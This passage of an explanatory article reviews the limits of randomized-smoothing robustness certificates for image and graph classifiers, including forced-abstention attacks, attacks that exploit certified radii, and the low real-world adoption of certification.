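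This is a good reason to certify the ball, but the certificate does not protect against the Shadow Attack. An operator whose attackers can alter images freely needs other defences too. A radius is also hard to interpret without knowing the data. Cullen and colleagues point out that a ball of radius 2 might contain all the other samples in one dataset and none in another.

### A constant prediction can be wrong

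Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, always with 75% of the vote. Every input then gets a certified radius of 0.67σ, although the predictions carry no information.

The usual safeguard is to measure certified accuracy on labelled test data. With ten equally common classes, this classifier would score only 10%. Mangal and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling error, certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy under attack for new images. The theorem assumes that these images, before any attack, come from the same distribution as the test data, and that no change within the certified size alters an image's true class.

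This limit is an average, but a user has a single prediction and no label to check it against. Certified accuracy does not show how often a certified prediction is right, because it leaves out the wrong predictions that also receive certificates. Suppose 494 of 1,000 test images are certified with the correct class and another 106 with a wrong one. Certified accuracy is then 49.4%, while 82% of the certified predictions are right. Developers could report both figures from the same test run.

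### Certificates for inputs that are already altered

A deployed system computes the radius around the image it receives, and an attacker may already have changed that image. Cullen and colleagues conclude that certificates don't help distinguish clean inputs from attacked ones.

If the operator can limit how far an attacker moves an input, the certified radius can be used to reject predictions that the attack has changed. Suppose a smoothed classifier takes a single number and returns A below 0 and B above it. An attacker moves an input from −0.3 to 0.2, a change of 0.5. The classifier now returns B, but its certified radius is at most 0.2, so a system that accepts only predictions with a radius of at least 0.5 rejects it. To get B accepted, the attacker would have to move the input to at least 0.5, a change of at least 0.8.

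The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions. Suppose the original input has certified radius R and the system requires radius τ. To get a different class accepted, the attacker has to move the input at least R + τ, because the balls around the original and altered inputs have different classes and so cannot overlap. Mangal and colleagues prove the basic case, that if τ is at least as large as the attacker's limit, every accepted prediction is the same as the one for the original input.

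A positive radius alone therefore proves little about whether someone has tampered with the input, and the operator has to choose τ to match the expected attack. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker with a known limit, but argue that real attackers need not respect one. The Shadow Attack succeeds because it does not stay within such a limit.

With smoothing, each check can return a false certificate with probability up to α, so an attacker who submits many images has many chances to get one. Each check also needs many noisy copies of the image. Mangal and colleagues think this takes too much computation at prediction time, and they recommend networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound, which several of them develop themselves. Cullen and colleagues are less worried about the time, since the noisy copies can run in parallel on many processors.

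### Forcing the system to abstain

An attacker may be able to do harm just by making the classifier abstain. If abstentions go to human reviewers, too many abstentions could overwhelm them. Cohen and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that a perturbation just inside the certified radius can cause an abstention by bringing the vote close to an even split.

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the certified radius is 1.16. In the worst case, changing the input by 1.15 cuts the share of class A to 51%. PREDICT returns a class only if it gets at least 553 of 1,000 votes, so it would abstain more than 99% of the time, even though the smoothed prediction has not changed.

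Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which A keeps a clear lead. With two classes, A keeps at least 60% of the vote within

σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(0.6)) = 1.04.

At a top-class probability of 60%, PREDICT with 1,000 votes abstains about once in a thousand calls. Protecting against forced abstention therefore reduces the radius by about a tenth in this example.

Rejecting every prediction with a small certified radius makes a system easier to disrupt. A change of length r can shorten the radius by up to r, so an image is guaranteed to pass a threshold of 0.5 after an attack of length 0.5 only if its radius was at least 1.0 before the attack. With noise training on ImageNet at σ = 0.5, 45.8% of images had a correct prediction with a radius of at least 0.5, but only 37.2% had one with a radius of at least 1.0. For the 8.6% between these two radii, an attacker might turn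 a correct, accepted prediction into a rejection. Mangal and colleagues concede that attackers can exploit failed checks to make a model less useful.

*EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) uses an attack of this kind on graphs. It starts with many candidate sets of edge changes, keeps those that leave the fewest nodes certified, and recombines and randomly alters them to produce new candidates. The attacked certificates covered up to three deleted edges. On the citation graph Cora-ML, changing at most 5% of the edges pushed certified accuracy below that of a network that ignores edges.

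The smoothed model's accuracy stayed the same, so a test on labelled nodes would not have revealed the attack. An operator would also have to monitor the share of predictions that still receive certificates.

### What a radius tells an attacker

Certificates also show which inputs are easiest to attack. Wang, Pang and Dong (2023), in *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses*, use this to attack graph neural networks. For each node, they compute K, the number of edge changes its certificate covers, and multiply the node's term in the attack's objective by 1/(1 + e^K). A node with K = 0 gets a weight of 0.5, while one with K = 3 gets 0.05, so the attack directs most of its edge changes at nodes with small K.

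The attacker could change node pairs, up to 20% of the number of edges. On the citation graph Cora, the weights lowered the network's accuracy from 71% to 66% under one attack and from 62% to 55% under an attack on the training graph. Weights based on the number of neighbours lowered accuracy only to 70% and 61%, respectively.

The target was an ordinary graph network without smoothing, and the attacker computed the certificates, so keeping the radii secret would not have stopped this attack.

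Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, attack smoothed image classifiers directly. Their method works in two stages:

1. Move the image in the direction that most reduces the lead of the top class. Each step has to end outside the certified balls found so far, because no adversarial example lies inside them.
2. Once the class has changed, move back towards the original image. Each step stays inside a certified ball for the new class, so the image remains an adversarial example while the change gets smaller.

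On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, this took 4.5 seconds per image and succeeded on 63% of images. PGD, a standard attack that follows the model's gradients, took 51 seconds per image and succeeded on 82%.

Cullen, Liu and colleagues recommend releasing only the predicted class. Hiding the radius alone is useless if the system publishes vote shares, because anyone who knows σ can calculate the radius from them. But an attacker with a copy of the model can compute the hidden values, and one without a copy can train a substitute, so secrecy mainly makes an attack harder. Neither attack finds an adversarial example inside a valid certificate's perturbation set.

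### How far beyond the radius do attacks succeed?

A successful attack proves that the smoothed classifier is not robust at that distance. The distance to the nearest change of class therefore lies between the certified radius and the size of the smallest successful attack. The table shows the results of the two-stage attack, and its last column gives the typical amount by which successful attacks exceeded the certified radius.

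| Dataset | σ | Success rate | Median attack size | Excess over certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 90% | 2.02 | 82% |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 97% | 2.23 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91% | 0.83 | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 96% | 1.26 | 56% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63% | 1.14 | 127% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52% | 1.43 | 157% |

If a CIFAR-10 image has a certified radius of 0.50 and an attack fools the model at a distance of 0.78, a perfect proof could add at most 0.28 to the radius. Any larger radius would require a better model. Whenever the attack distance exceeds the certified radius by 56%, the certificate already covers about 64% of that distance. Loose proofs can account for at most the remaining 36%, and part of that may exist because the attack missed a smaller change that would also fool the model.

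Most of the shortfall in certified accuracy at larger radii on CIFAR-10 comes from weak models. At σ = 0.5, about 45% of the attacked images have an adversarial example within 0.83, so no proof could certify a radius above 0.83 for them.

The evidence for ImageNet is less clear. The certificates cover only about 39% to 44% of the distance at which attacks succeed, and the attack failed on more than a third of the images. Loose proofs, weak attacks or both could explain these results.

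The Gaussian radius is already tight, so certifying a larger radius for the same model requires more information about the base classifier than its vote.

### Use outside research

Neither of the two general assessments describes a deployed system that relies on randomized smoothing. Mangal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that certified defences were "not widely adopted", even though companies were willing to deploy models vulnerable to adversarial examples. In 2025, the position paper still described certification research projects as having low technology readiness.

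The position paper attributes part of the problem to missing information. Papers rarely compare the memory, time and hardware that different methods need, and the competition for neural network verifiers did not include smoothing. The paper proposes shared, openly audited software like OpenDP, a project that checks the code and proofs of differential privacy tools.

They also consider the objection that any added robustness is worth having and that today's users are specialists who understand the limits. They reply that specialists pass their results to managers and customers, who may take "certified" to mean secure and neglect other safeguards. This is a prediction, and they call for studies of how such wording affects users' expectations.
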